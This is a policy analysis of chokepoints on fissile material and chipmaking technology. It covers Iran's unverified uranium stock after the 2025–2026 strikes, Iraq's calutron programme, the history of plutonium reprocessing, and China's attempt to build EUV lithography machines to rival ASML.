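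Breakout time could be shorter than calculated if Iran has hidden sites, since the calculation counts only known plants and stocks. In a statement to the agency's board on 9 June 2025, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations (IAEA, 2025). The agency could not determine whether the material was still outside safeguards. It had also lost track of centrifuge production, because it could no longer monitor the workshops after February 2021 and Iran removed the remaining surveillance equipment in June 2022. The IAEA does not expect ever to reconstruct those records. Inspectors could still count the centrifuges in the declared plants, but they could not rule out that Iran had made more and stored them elsewhere.

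A short breakout time is therefore good evidence that a state could make the material quickly, but a long one is less reassuring because it depends on inspectors having found everything. Breakout time also does not measure intent. Iran spent several years within weeks of being able to make enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb but, as far as anybody knows, did not do so.

### The missing uranium

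On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA that it intended to set up another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and they ended on 24 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

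The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on the day the bombing started. News reports often treat this figure, the best known for the stock, as a verified count, but the agency last verified the stock on 17 May. It based the estimate on information from Iran, inspections up to 12 June and the plants' past output. The agency judged that the material would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after US-Israeli strikes* (2026).

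Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how much of its enriched uranium survives. On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister wrote to Grossi that the country would take special measures to protect its nuclear equipment and materials, and Grossi answered that Iran must declare any transfer. In March 2026 Grossi said the IAEA believed that a significant amount was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. But the IAEA said in its report of 1 September that it could not establish the current size, composition or location of the declared stock, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

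Inspectors also lack basic information about the Isfahan enrichment plant (IFEP). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November in which the agency wrote that it "does not know IFEP's exact location" or whether there is nuclear material inside. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in the tunnels, which were among the targets in June 2025. Iran has let inspectors visit some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but none of the facilities bombed that month.

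The usual breakout calculation no longer works because the IAEA doesn't know how much enriched uranium Iran has or how many of its centrifuges work. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, written soon after the strikes, asked what the best open-source estimate of Iran's current breakout time was, and later events have made that question harder to answer. If Iran had only its declared plants, it may be unable to enrich uranium in any quantity. If it has kept both its 60% enriched uranium and a modest number of working centrifuges, it could be fairly close to having enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb, because only about 2% of the enrichment work remains.

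### What the bombing achieved and what it cost

Supply controls had slowed Iran's programme and made it easier to trace, but they never reduced the number of centrifuges, as 12 days of bombing did. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium at the plants they hit (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). The IAEA judged from satellite images that the underground halls at Natanz had taken direct hits and that Fordow had probably suffered very significant damage. The strikes also hit centrifuge-part workshops that export controls could no longer affect, and the part of the Isfahan conversion plant that produced uranium metal, which a weapon would need.

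The damage to the declared plants is well supported, even though nobody has been able to check it on the ground, but how long it delayed a potential weapon is less clear. JNS (2026) reports that after the strikes, US intelligence lengthened its estimate of the time Iran would need to build a complete weapon to about nine to twelve months. Two months into a second war, which began on 28 February 2026, Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters that the estimate had not changed. The attacks in that war focused mostly on conventional military targets, although Israel hit several important nuclear facilities. Oleksandr Bulin, summarising the Reuters report for the news site Babel, writes that the unchanged estimate suggests a serious setback would require removing or destroying the highly enriched uranium.

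The separative work formula shows why the stock of 60% uranium matters so much. Centrifuges have already done work on it that Iran would not have to repeat. If a military campaign destroys the centrifuges but leaves this uranium, Iran knows how to make more centrifuges and would need fewer of them than if it had to start again with natural uranium. Losing the plants still matters, because rebuilding would be difficult for a country under blockade, with damaged workshops and foreign intelligence services watching for new construction.

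Like the bombing, the 2015 deal removed most of Iran's enrichment capacity, but it did so without destroying the machines. Iran also sent nearly all of its enriched uranium abroad, which bombing has not achieved, and inspectors could check the result. The IAEA says monitoring the deal and the Additional Protocol costs about €10.4 million a year. But the deal depended on both the United States and Iran continuing to want it, and the United States left in less than three years.

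Iran's own decisions caused inspectors to lose the record of its centrifuge production years before the bombing. But until June 2025, they could still measure the enriched uranium and enter the plants that made it. Since then they have relied mainly on satellite images, which can show a collapsed tunnel entrance but not what is behind it. Inspectors can easily identify uranium by its radiation, but only if they can bring an instrument close to it. In November 2025, the IAEA warned that the longer it could not verify Iran's declared material, the greater the risk that it could not give assurance that none had gone to other uses (IAEA 2025).

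The attacks also gave Iran an argument for keeping inspectors out. Its ambassador to the IAEA said in September 2026 that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". Later that month, President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Iran now treats access as something to trade, although its safeguards agreement already requires it.

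An agreement seemed possible in June 2026, when the two governments signed a memorandum on ending the war. AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported that Grossi expected inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, but that Tehran said they could come only after a final deal. By July Trump had declared the ceasefire over. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council again. Sanctions followed the 2006 referral, but the Arms Control Association thinks a repeat is unlikely because Russia and China opposed the new resolution and can veto any action by the Council. The earlier sanctions had already returned automatically in September 2025, after France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the "snapback" mechanism of the 2015 deal.

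The United States carried out new strikes in November. Trump said on 1 December that Washington no longer wanted a deal, according to CGTN's *Trump says US no longer seeking Iran agreement* (2026). Unless one of the two governments changes its position, the inspectors have no date for returning to Fordow, Natanz or the tunnels at Isfahan.

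## Iraq's calutrons and plutonium reprocessing as other routes to fissile material

Iran's programme relies on centrifuges, but a state can get fissile material in other ways. It can enrich uranium with magnets, as the United States did for the Hiroshima bomb, or make plutonium in a reactor and separate it from the used fuel. Iraq worked on both before 1991, along with several other methods.

### Why Iraq chose the calutron

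In 1976 Iraq bought a 40-megawatt research reactor, Osirak, from France. Israel bombed it in June 1981, just before it was due to start, because the Israeli government believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for weapons. According to Albright's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997), Iraqi scientists had put the reactor's maximum output at 2 kg of plutonium a year. Unofficial French estimates were about twice as high, and Israeli estimates about four times as high.

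Iraq first tried to buy a replacement reactor and, when it couldn't, started a secret project to build one. Late in 1981 it also decided to enrich uranium. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who ran the enrichment programme, later told inspectors that it could not have gone ahead without the Israeli attack. The raid does seem to have moved Iraq's main effort from reactors to enrichment, though Jaffar had reason to blame Israel and Iraqi scientists were already studying enrichment before it.

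Iraqi reviewers that year ranked electromagnetic separation first and gaseous diffusion second, and judged the gas centrifuge too difficult. Electromagnetic separation uses the calutron, a machine that sends a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of uranium-235 slightly more sharply than that of the heavier uranium-238, so the two isotopes land in different places. The physics is simple, but each machine processes very little uranium, and workers have to stop it after each run to recover the product and all the uranium that missed the collectors.

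The Manhattan Project ran more than 1,100 calutrons at Oak Ridge. The US government shut nearly all of them soon after the war, because gaseous diffusion was much cheaper, and later declassified much of the technology. By the 1980s no supplier country had the main equipment for calutrons on its nuclear control list. Davis and Kay, who both served on the inspection teams, recall in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that some experts found it hard to believe Iraq had relied on such an unpromising method, even after inspectors had begun to uncover it.

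The drawbacks that made calutrons unattractive to rich countries mattered less to Iraq. The 1981 review noted that published work described the method well, that the equipment was on no control list, and that Iraq could build the prototypes itself. Large stationary machines also suited engineers with little experience of fast-spinning parts, and if one machine broke down, the others could keep running. Iraq had plenty of cheap electricity, including hydroelectric capacity that was idle much of the time. The review acknowledged that calutrons would take years to develop, have high costs, require a lot of labour and waste uranium.

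### Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat

Iraq first separated uranium isotopes with calutrons in January 1986, at its Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. A Yugoslav company then built a full-size plant at Tarmiya, north of the capital, believing it was building workshops for heavy military equipment. Iraq planned to install 90 separators there and buried the power lines to hide how much electricity the plant used. An Iraqi contractor copied the Tarmiya plans for a twin plant at Ash Sharqat, about 200 km northwest of Baghdad, as a backup in case someone found and destroyed the first.

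Each plant was supposed to make about 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year from natural uranium. Each could have made 40 to 50 kg a year from uranium enriched to 2.5%, for the same reason that Iran's stock of 60% uranium would shorten a breakout. Iraq therefore looked abroad for low-enriched uranium outside IAEA safeguards. It said it had asked Brazil for about five tonnes around the end of 1989 and that Brazil had refused.

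Estimates of the cost vary widely. Davis and Kay thought that the whole nuclear weapons programme, with some 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, might have cost $5 billion to $10 billion, and that Tarmiya alone would have cost $2 billion to $3 billion. Albright later put all of Iraq's enrichment work, by at least five methods, at more than $1 billion. An Iraqi document that inspectors seized priced the Yugoslav construction contract at about $110 million, with another $55 million set aside for chemical buildings and the power station. The first estimates of Tarmiya's cost were probably much too high.

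Iraq got little enriched uranium for the money it spent. When US aircraft bombed Tarmiya in January 1991, eight of the 90 separators were operating, and Ash Sharqat had none. In November 1990, their best month, the eight machines together produced about 150 g of uranium enriched to 4%, roughly 5% of what their designers had intended.

Tuwaitha and Tarmiya together made about 1.3 kg of low-enriched uranium. It contained less than 75 g of uranium-235, a tiny fraction of the roughly 25 kg needed for a bomb. If the waste contained 0.3% uranium-235, the enrichment took about 11 separative work units (SWU), which a dozen of Iran's oldest centrifuges can do in a year. Only 7.3 g of the uranium was enriched above 20%. Khidhir Hamza, a former senior official in the nuclear programme, told Albright that the staff made it partly to quiet critics of Jaffar's slow progress.

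Early reports made Iraq look closer to a bomb than it was. In July, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that knowledgeable people believed Iraq would have tested one before the end of the year without the war. Davis and Kay thought Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material. Albright, working from the programme's monthly reports, thought Tarmiya could not have made its first 15 kg from natural uranium before mid-1993, and probably not until at least a year or two after that.

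Tarmiya came to the US military's attention almost by accident. Analysts thought it might be a centrifuge or missile plant. Early in the war, an aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the site's largest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. Large air raids followed on Tarmiya and on Ash Sharqat, which had identical buildings.

Even then, nobody outside Iraq knew what the buildings were for. IAEA inspectors arrived in May 1991 under a UN Security Council resolution that gave them far wider powers than usual. They ruled out centrifuges and missiles at Tarmiya but could not explain its enormous power supply until a defector described an electromagnetic project. Observers also saw Iraqis repeatedly burying, digging up and moving large round objects, which were parts of the magnets. FAS credits these "saucer-like objects" with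 revealing the calutrons.

On 28 June, inspectors turned up without warning at a military compound near Fallujah. The guards kept them out but let a few of them climb a water tower, where they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Other inspectors drove around the compound and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men shot at them. Most of the load came from Tarmiya. Under heavy pressure from the UN, Iraq then declared its enrichment programmes.

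### Whether export controls slowed Iraq down

Few export rules covered the equipment Iraq bought for its calutrons, but Iraq still ordered in small lots from different firms and gave false explanations of what the goods were for. According to Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks' *EMIS Procurement*, six European companies supplied more than 5,600 tonnes of soft iron for the magnets. The programme would still have needed imports to expand after 1990, so suppliers could have obstructed it if they had known how their goods would be used.

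Export controls affected which enrichment method Iraq chose. A diffusion plant needed many controlled items that Iraq could not make, and Iraqi officials told inspectors they had dropped the idea partly because buying supplies would have attracted attention. Iraq's separate centrifuge effort, which relied on German engineers, could not get all the parts for its 50 planned test machines because export controls had tightened.

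It is harder to say how much this delayed Iraq. Nine years of work for 1.3 kg looks poor beside the average of 25 months that Kemp's unaided centrifuge programmes took to develop a basic machine. But Iraq's planners had rejected the centrifuge mainly because they doubted that their engineers could build it. Unreliable components and a shortage of trained staff then held back the calutrons, and export controls caused neither problem. Controls probably slowed the programme further. The refusal to supply low-enriched uranium may have mattered more than any limit on equipment, since that uranium would have roughly tripled the planned output.

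The delay also had a drawback, because it came from using a method that nobody was watching. Albright sees no reason why both plants could not have eventually approached full operation if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait. Foreign governments might then have learned of the calutrons only after Iraq had a bomb.

Rather than wait for the calutrons, Iraq's leaders ordered scientists in August 1990 to take highly enriched uranium from the country's research-reactor fuel, which was under IAEA safeguards, and build a single bomb within six months. The project was several months behind schedule when the air war stopped it. The plan would not have needed calutrons or centrifuges on a large scale, because other countries had already done most of the enrichment.

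### Plutonium and India's test

Reprocessing relies on ordinary chemistry. The United States and other governments made the basics public at a UN conference in Geneva in 1955, when they expected power stations to run on recycled plutonium.

Building and running a reprocessing plant is much harder, because the radiation from used fuel can kill an unprotected person within minutes. Operators have to dissolve and process the fuel by remote control behind thick concrete. A reactor large enough to make the plutonium is also hard to hide, because satellites can see its cooling system releasing a great deal of heat.

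A reactor that runs on natural uranium makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. A 40-megawatt reactor operating 250 days a year would make about 10 kg annually, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. Extracting a few kilograms takes only a modest shielded building, much smaller than a plant that reprocesses fuel from a whole country's power stations. Outsiders are therefore more likely to notice the reactor than the reprocessing building.

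On 18 May 1974, India exploded a plutonium device in what it described as a peaceful test. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a publicly known research reactor that Canada had supplied, according to ORF's *India's responsible nuclear exceptionalism*. The United States had provided heavy water, which such reactors use to sustain the reaction. The test surprised Washington, partly because US intelligence agencies had not been looking for signs of one, as the National Security Archive's *U.S. Post-Mortem on 1974 Indian Test Criticized Intelligence Community Performance* (2011) recounts. India did not build a significant arsenal for more than two decades afterward, but exporters changed their rules almost immediately.

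Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required safeguards on exports of nuclear equipment and material, but it did not cover technology or discourage the sale of enrichment or reprocessing plants. France, a major exporter, had not signed the treaty. American officials thought West Germany and Japan would not accept new limits unless France did.

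The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how Kissinger brought France into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. French diplomats did not want to join a group that poorer countries might see as a cartel, so Kissinger promised that suppliers would decide by consensus, keep their meetings confidential and leave existing contracts alone. The group's seven governments, including the Soviet Union's, began meeting in London in April 1975. Canada wanted buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, but France refused.

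The voluntary guidelines the group agreed on that autumn called for "restraint" in selling sensitive technology and listed goods that suppliers should export only under safeguards. George Vest, the American official who handled the talks, thought they closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing the technology itself. The guidelines also left out dual-use goods, a gap that Khan's buyers soon exploited.

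The group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members disagreed about what to do next, and met again only after the Gulf War had exposed Iraq's programme. In 1992 it adopted controls on dual-use goods. Both of the exporters' main sets of rules were responses to failures, first India's test and then Iraq's calutrons.

### Reprocessing in South Korea, Pakistan and Taiwan

Reprocessing was a tighter chokepoint than its published chemistry suggests, because most countries new to it wanted to buy a plant and few companies could deliver a working one. France was the most willing seller. South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, doubted that the United States would keep protecting his country, and his government opened talks with France in 1972. In April 1975 it signed a contract for a plant with the French firm Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles.

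The sale was legal. South Korea had just ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA's board approved safeguards for the plant that September. But the United States and Canada opposed it. Canada was selling South Korea a power reactor and made that deal depend on South Korea giving up the reprocessing plant. The United States linked its nuclear assistance to the same demand. South Korea cancelled the contract in January 1976.

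Historians have mostly attributed South Korea's withdrawal to American pressure and renewed promises of protection. Choi and Lee (2024), in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, add that France was no longer a dependable seller. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted American missile and computer technology, but powerful people in the French government favoured nuclear exports. Giscard therefore held up approval of the project and asked Washington to get South Korea to withdraw. South Korea gave in once it realised the plant would not arrive.

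Pakistan was harder to stop. In 1976 it signed a contract with France for a reprocessing plant at Chashma. Kissinger objected, but the French foreign minister answered that the sale was consistent with what the suppliers had agreed in London, as a note to the State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* records. France decided that December to stop selling such plants but apparently left Pakistan's contract in place, according to *French nuclear decision*, a newspaper report from the time. France cancelled the contract in 1978. The Wilson Center's *Smith-Jacomet Meeting*, a US embassy cable, reports that French officials would not announce the cancellation because they feared controversy at home.

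Pakistan secretly tried to acquire the technology to finish Chashma by itself but struggled. Its centrifuge programme, which had started before the cancellation, did better, and US intelligence soon warned that Pakistan might obtain the main parts it still lacked. According to the National Security Archive, American officials thought that export controls could at least delay the programme and make it more expensive. The cancellation probably kept Pakistan from having plutonium for many years, but Pakistan still built a bomb, using enriched uranium for its first weapons.

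The United States had more influence in Taiwan and used it repeatedly. Taiwan had a Canadian research reactor of the same model as India's, and US intelligence estimated in 1972 that the reactor could supply plutonium for two weapons a year. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes confrontations in 1976, 1977 and 1978. After the first, Taiwan promised to give up all work related to reprocessing, but American inspectors found suspicious research the next year and signs of a secret uranium enrichment programme in 1978. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate."

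Taiwan did not keep its promises. In January 1988 Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of its nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States. Taiwan's research reactor had been publicly known for years, but it took an informant to expose the work on reprocessing. After Chang left, American officials found a hot cell, a shielded room for handling radioactive material, at the institute. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there. Washington made it dismantle the hot cell and shut down the reactor.

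### Yongbyon and the routes that remain

North Korea succeeded with plutonium even though other governments could see what it was doing. A small reactor at its Yongbyon nuclear complex began operating in 1986. The reactor used natural uranium and graphite, which North Korea could produce, so the country needed neither an enrichment plant nor heavy water. The basic design resembled British reactors of the 1950s, about which Britain had published a good deal. North Korea also built its own reprocessing plant nearby.

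In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their measurements. An agreement with the United States froze the reactor and reprocessing plant from 1994, but it collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and separated more plutonium. It tested its first bomb in October 2006. Seeing the reactor gave the United States years of warning and made the freeze possible, but Washington could not make it last.

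North Korea also added the uranium route. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a centrifuge plant at Yongbyon, and it has kept building since. The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) reports that a new building there could hold up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that the outside of an extension to the original plant was complete by late October. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009 and relies on satellite images and published material.

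How long a state needs to build a bomb depends on the fastest route still open to it. If centrifuges would take five years and plutonium seven, even a perfect ban on centrifuges would delay the bomb by only two years. Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor and France's cancellation of the Chashma reprocessing plant each closed a plutonium route, but Iraq and Pakistan went ahead with enrichment.

Pursuing several routes does not always make a programme faster. Iraq spread its effort over at least five enrichment methods while it was short of trained people, and none of the methods produced enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Combining routes can help, though, because low-enriched uranium from one kind of plant can feed another. The Manhattan Project fed its calutrons this way, and Iraq planned to do the same.

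The more successful interventions aimed to close several routes at once. American pressure on Taiwan covered both reprocessing and enrichment, and the 2015 nuclear deal required Iran to limit its centrifuges and disable the core of its unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak. Such measures depend on what a government stands to lose, and North Korea, unlike South Korea and Taiwan, did not rely on the United States for its security.

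High-bandwidth memory cannot replace a missing processor in an AI accelerator the way plutonium can replace enriched uranium in a weapon. Blocking a single production step can therefore stop production, unless the buyer finds a way around it, as Chinese firms have tried to do with EUV lithography.

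## ASML's EUV machines and China's attempt to copy them

ASML, the only maker of EUV lithography machines, has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not made working chips. The threat to ASML's monopoly depends on which parts of the machine are hard to copy.

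### How an EUV machine prints a chip

A lithography machine directs light at a patterned plate, the mask, and shrinks the image onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating called photoresist. How fine a pattern it can print depends on the wavelength and the optics. ASML's *Strategic report* gives the relationship as

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of the smallest structure the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how well the optics gather and focus it. The factor k₁ covers improvements in the rest of the process, and in practice chipmakers can't get it much below 0.3. At that value, an immersion DUV machine with 193 nm light and an NA of 1.35 can print structures of about 43 nm in one exposure. ASML's standard EUV machine, with 13.5 nm light and an NA of 0.33, can print structures of about 12 nm. Its newest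 type has an NA of 0.55 and reaches about 7 nm.

No ordinary lamp produces enough 13.5 nm EUV light, so ASML makes it from tin. A generator fires tiny droplets of molten tin across a vacuum chamber, and a laser hits them 50,000 times a second. The first pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into plasma at about 200,000°C, which gives off the light. The laser has to keep hitting droplets all day, and the tin must not build up on the large curved mirror that collects the light.

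Nearly everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the light has to travel through a vacuum, and the machine uses mirrors where older ones use lenses. Even the mask is a mirror. A very good EUV mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections. If the mirrors reflected 65% instead, less than half as much light would reach the wafer. The German company Zeiss makes ASML's mirrors, which take months to produce.

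The machine prints the wafer one small area at a time, moving the mask and the wafer past the beam in sync. A chip has dozens of layers, and each has to line up with the one below to within a few nanometres. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, writes in *Financial performance* that at this level of accuracy a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree may have huge implications. The current standard machine, the NXE:3800E, still processes 220 wafers an hour.

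### Why only ASML makes them

A consortium began commercial development of EUV in 1997, and ASML joined it two years later. The company had a working prototype in 2001, but chips made with its machines did not reach the market until 2019. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*.

In 2012 three of ASML's customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, agreed to buy about 23% of the company between them and to help fund its research. They also ran early machines in their own fabs, which gave ASML's engineers real production problems to fix. TSMC's director in charge of EUV described TSMC and ASML as "one team", according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a 2026 study by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

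Nikon and Canon, the Japanese firms that had once led the lithography market, dropped out, though Nikon built EUV prototypes. AI Futures Project thinks both companies failed at the last stage, making a machine that could process wafers reliably, in large numbers, and at a profit for its owner. Only a handful of chipmakers can afford EUV, so a second supplier would have had few potential customers.

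ASML has about 5,100 suppliers across the whole company, not just for EUV. Each EUV machine contains more than 100,000 components. A few of the suppliers would be extremely hard to replace, and ASML has tied them closely to itself. Zeiss makes the EUV optics through a subsidiary, Carl Zeiss SMT, which works exclusively with ASML and is 24.9% owned by it. In 2013, ASML bought Cymer, the American company that developed its light source. ASML's contracts forbid core suppliers from selling EUV components to other firms, so even a rival with unlimited money would have to develop its own equivalent of Zeiss.

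An EUV machine costs around $250 million. ASML recorded sales of 48 in 2025, 44 of the standard type and four with the higher numerical aperture, up from 44 in total the year before. EUV revenue rose 39%, much faster than the number of machines sold, partly because ASML charges more for machines that print more wafers, its management told investors (Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*). AI Futures Project puts the number shipped so far in the hundreds. Most should still be running, since about 95% of all machines ASML has sold in the last 30 years are still in use. Unlike AI chips, lithography machines can stay useful for decades.

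Even approved buyers cannot get as many EUV machines as they want. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, and that customers keep raising their forecasts. The shortage will ease for TSMC and Samsung as ASML builds more machines, but the extra production won't help Chinese firms, which are not approved to buy them.

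China also has some leverage. ASML's machines contain magnets that depend on rare earths. In 2025 China restricted rare earth exports, then suspended the new rules for a year as part of a trade agreement with the United States. ASML had been preparing for restrictions since early 2024 and reported no material effect on its customers.

### The Shenzhen prototype

The US government began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China, and a planned sale fell through in 2019 under that pressure. Dutch export rules have kept them out since.

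The prototype that Reuters described is in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. A team that included former ASML engineers finished it in early 2025 after reverse-engineering the company's technology. ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus and weigh 180 tonnes. After failing to match that size, the Chinese engineers made their prototype many times larger to get more power, and it nearly fills a factory floor. The Chinese government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved, which have thousands of engineers working on it.

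The optics are the prototype's main weakness. A state institute in Changchun fed EUV light into its optical system, which made the machine operational, but the mirrors still need a lot of improvement. The team has salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer. It also uses export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them. A camera films each desk, and the graduates earn a bonus when they reassemble a component successfully.

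Since ASML has never sold an EUV machine in China, many of the salvaged parts probably come from DUV machines. Those parts could help with moving and positioning the wafer, but DUV lenses are useless for EUV light. Scavenging also works much better for one machine than for a production line, because someone who can find enough parts for a prototype may not be able to find enough for fifty machines a year.

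The government aims to produce working chips on the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Most of this account comes from two unnamed people, and the Chinese authorities did not comment, so outsiders have no measurements of the machine's power, reliability or image quality.

No report of a working chip has followed. In August, James (2026) wrote in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that the prototype had still not produced one. In October, Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China is developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). Optics appear to remain a serious problem. In *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, Stanciuc (2026) cites a Financial Times finding that China's flagship machine for DUV, the older technology,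 uses Zeiss lenses sold only to ASML. If Chinese firms still need German lenses for DUV, they are unlikely to be close to making EUV mirrors to Zeiss's standard.

The light source may be advancing faster. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up with roots in a Tsinghua University plasma laboratory, showed a prototype source that, like ASML's, uses a laser to make plasma. The company says that 90% of the components are Chinese (Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*). Its product page lists an output above 15 watts and more than 100 hours of continuous operation. ASML's source produced 250 watts when it supported volume production in 2018, and ASML demonstrated 1,000 watts in April 2025. EconoTimes cautions that the figures are not directly comparable, because Langdao does not state where it measured the output. The source is only one part of a lithography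 machine, and exhibition staff expected it to reach mass production in three to five years.

### From light to a working chip to steady production

A machine that makes EUV light can still be many years from printing a working chip, and even then it may never print chips fast enough to be profitable. ASML had a prototype running in 2001. In 2008, AMD and IBM used an ASML demonstration machine to print a single layer of a working test chip. Chips made with EUV did not go on sale until 2019.

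Printing one good chip proves that the optics and alignment can work, but engineers can do it slowly and throw away the failures. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, gives the example of Esol, a Korean company that develops EUV sources for inspection equipment. He says one could truthfully announce that Esol had developed its own light source and printed a pattern, but this would mean little for commercial production.

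If output rises in proportion to power, ASML's 2018 machine would print about 7.5 wafers an hour with a 15-watt source, instead of 125. Matching a single NXE:3800E would take about 29 such machines. If each machine costs $250 million, lasts five years and runs 80% of the time, an exposure costs about $32 on the NXE:3800E and about $950 on the 15-watt machine. For a chip with 15 EUV layers, the cost per wafer is roughly $490 on the NXE:3800E and $14,000 on the 15-watt machine.

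No commercial chipmaker would choose the slow machine if it could buy ASML's. A government might accept the cost, because a wafer of AI processors can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars once the chips are in working accelerators. Its bigger problem would be volume, since the slow machine could finish about ten wafers a day, compared with about 280 for ASML's, even if it ran as reliably.

Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer who now works at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that China will have made meaningful progress if its EUV light source is powerful enough, reliable and not too dirty. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) also lists power and long-term stability as Langdao's main difficulties. A hundred hours is about four days, but a chip factory needs its machines to run all year with only brief stops.

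### Whether a state can move faster than ASML did

Koch has no doubt that China can eventually build an EUV machine and points out that it can build on existing work. ASML had to discover what worked. For example, it tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before switching to tin, and China can skip that step. Scientists have published decades of research on EUV, and China has recruited people who worked on ASML's machines. AI Futures Project adds that Chinese hackers have broken into ASML several times and that AI systems can already help with the millions of lines of code an EUV machine needs.

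Money is also less of a constraint for China than it was for ASML. ASML's suppliers had to convince themselves that EUV would be profitable, while Chinese suppliers know that their government wants the machine whatever it costs. The third phase of China's national chip fund aims to spend $48 billion and lists lithography among its targets. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the think tank CSIS, gives a figure of $43 billion for EUV alone, which is hard to reconcile with a fund of about that size for the whole chip industry. Demand would be strong too. Early EUV customers wanted tens of machines a year, and Chinese firms could want more than a hundred.

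China might also avoid ASML's design. A Tsinghua University group wants to generate EUV light with a particle accelerator, using a method called steady-state microbunching, and has reportedly received money for a test site at Xiongan, near Beijing. An accelerator might deliver far more power than tin droplets, but China would still need the mirrors, the masks and the rest of the machine. In the United States, xLight plans to feed accelerator light into ASML's machines, which would preserve the Dutch company's monopoly, and Substrate hopes to replace those machines with X-ray lithography.

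Electron beams are a less promising way around EUV. Officials in Hangzhou announced a machine called Xizhi that draws lines 8 nm wide on the wafer without a mask. It works point by point, and CSIS considers it far too slow for making AI chips in volume.

Doubts about China's progress come partly from announcements like that one. CSIS argues that Chinese local governments, universities and companies have good reason to exaggerate, because positive news brings them funding and attention from Beijing. Ahn suspects that some of the publicity is meant to persuade the United States that its export controls are pointless. Ahn recalls a Chinese DUV machine that drew a lot of attention a few years ago but, as far as Ahn has heard, never went into mass production. These suspicions apply less to the Shenzhen project, because its managers tried to keep it secret.

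ASML's partnership with its customers may be harder to copy than any component. Engineers improve a lithography machine by running real wafers through it and finding out why some fail. ASML did this with the world's three best chipmakers. Chinese fabs have less experience at the leading edge and have usually preferred ASML's DUV machines to domestic ones, because using a worse machine reduces their output. Their government can order them to cooperate, but their engineers may struggle to tell whether a wafer failed because of the lithography machine or another step. Export controls on etching, deposition and measuring tools make such tests even harder.

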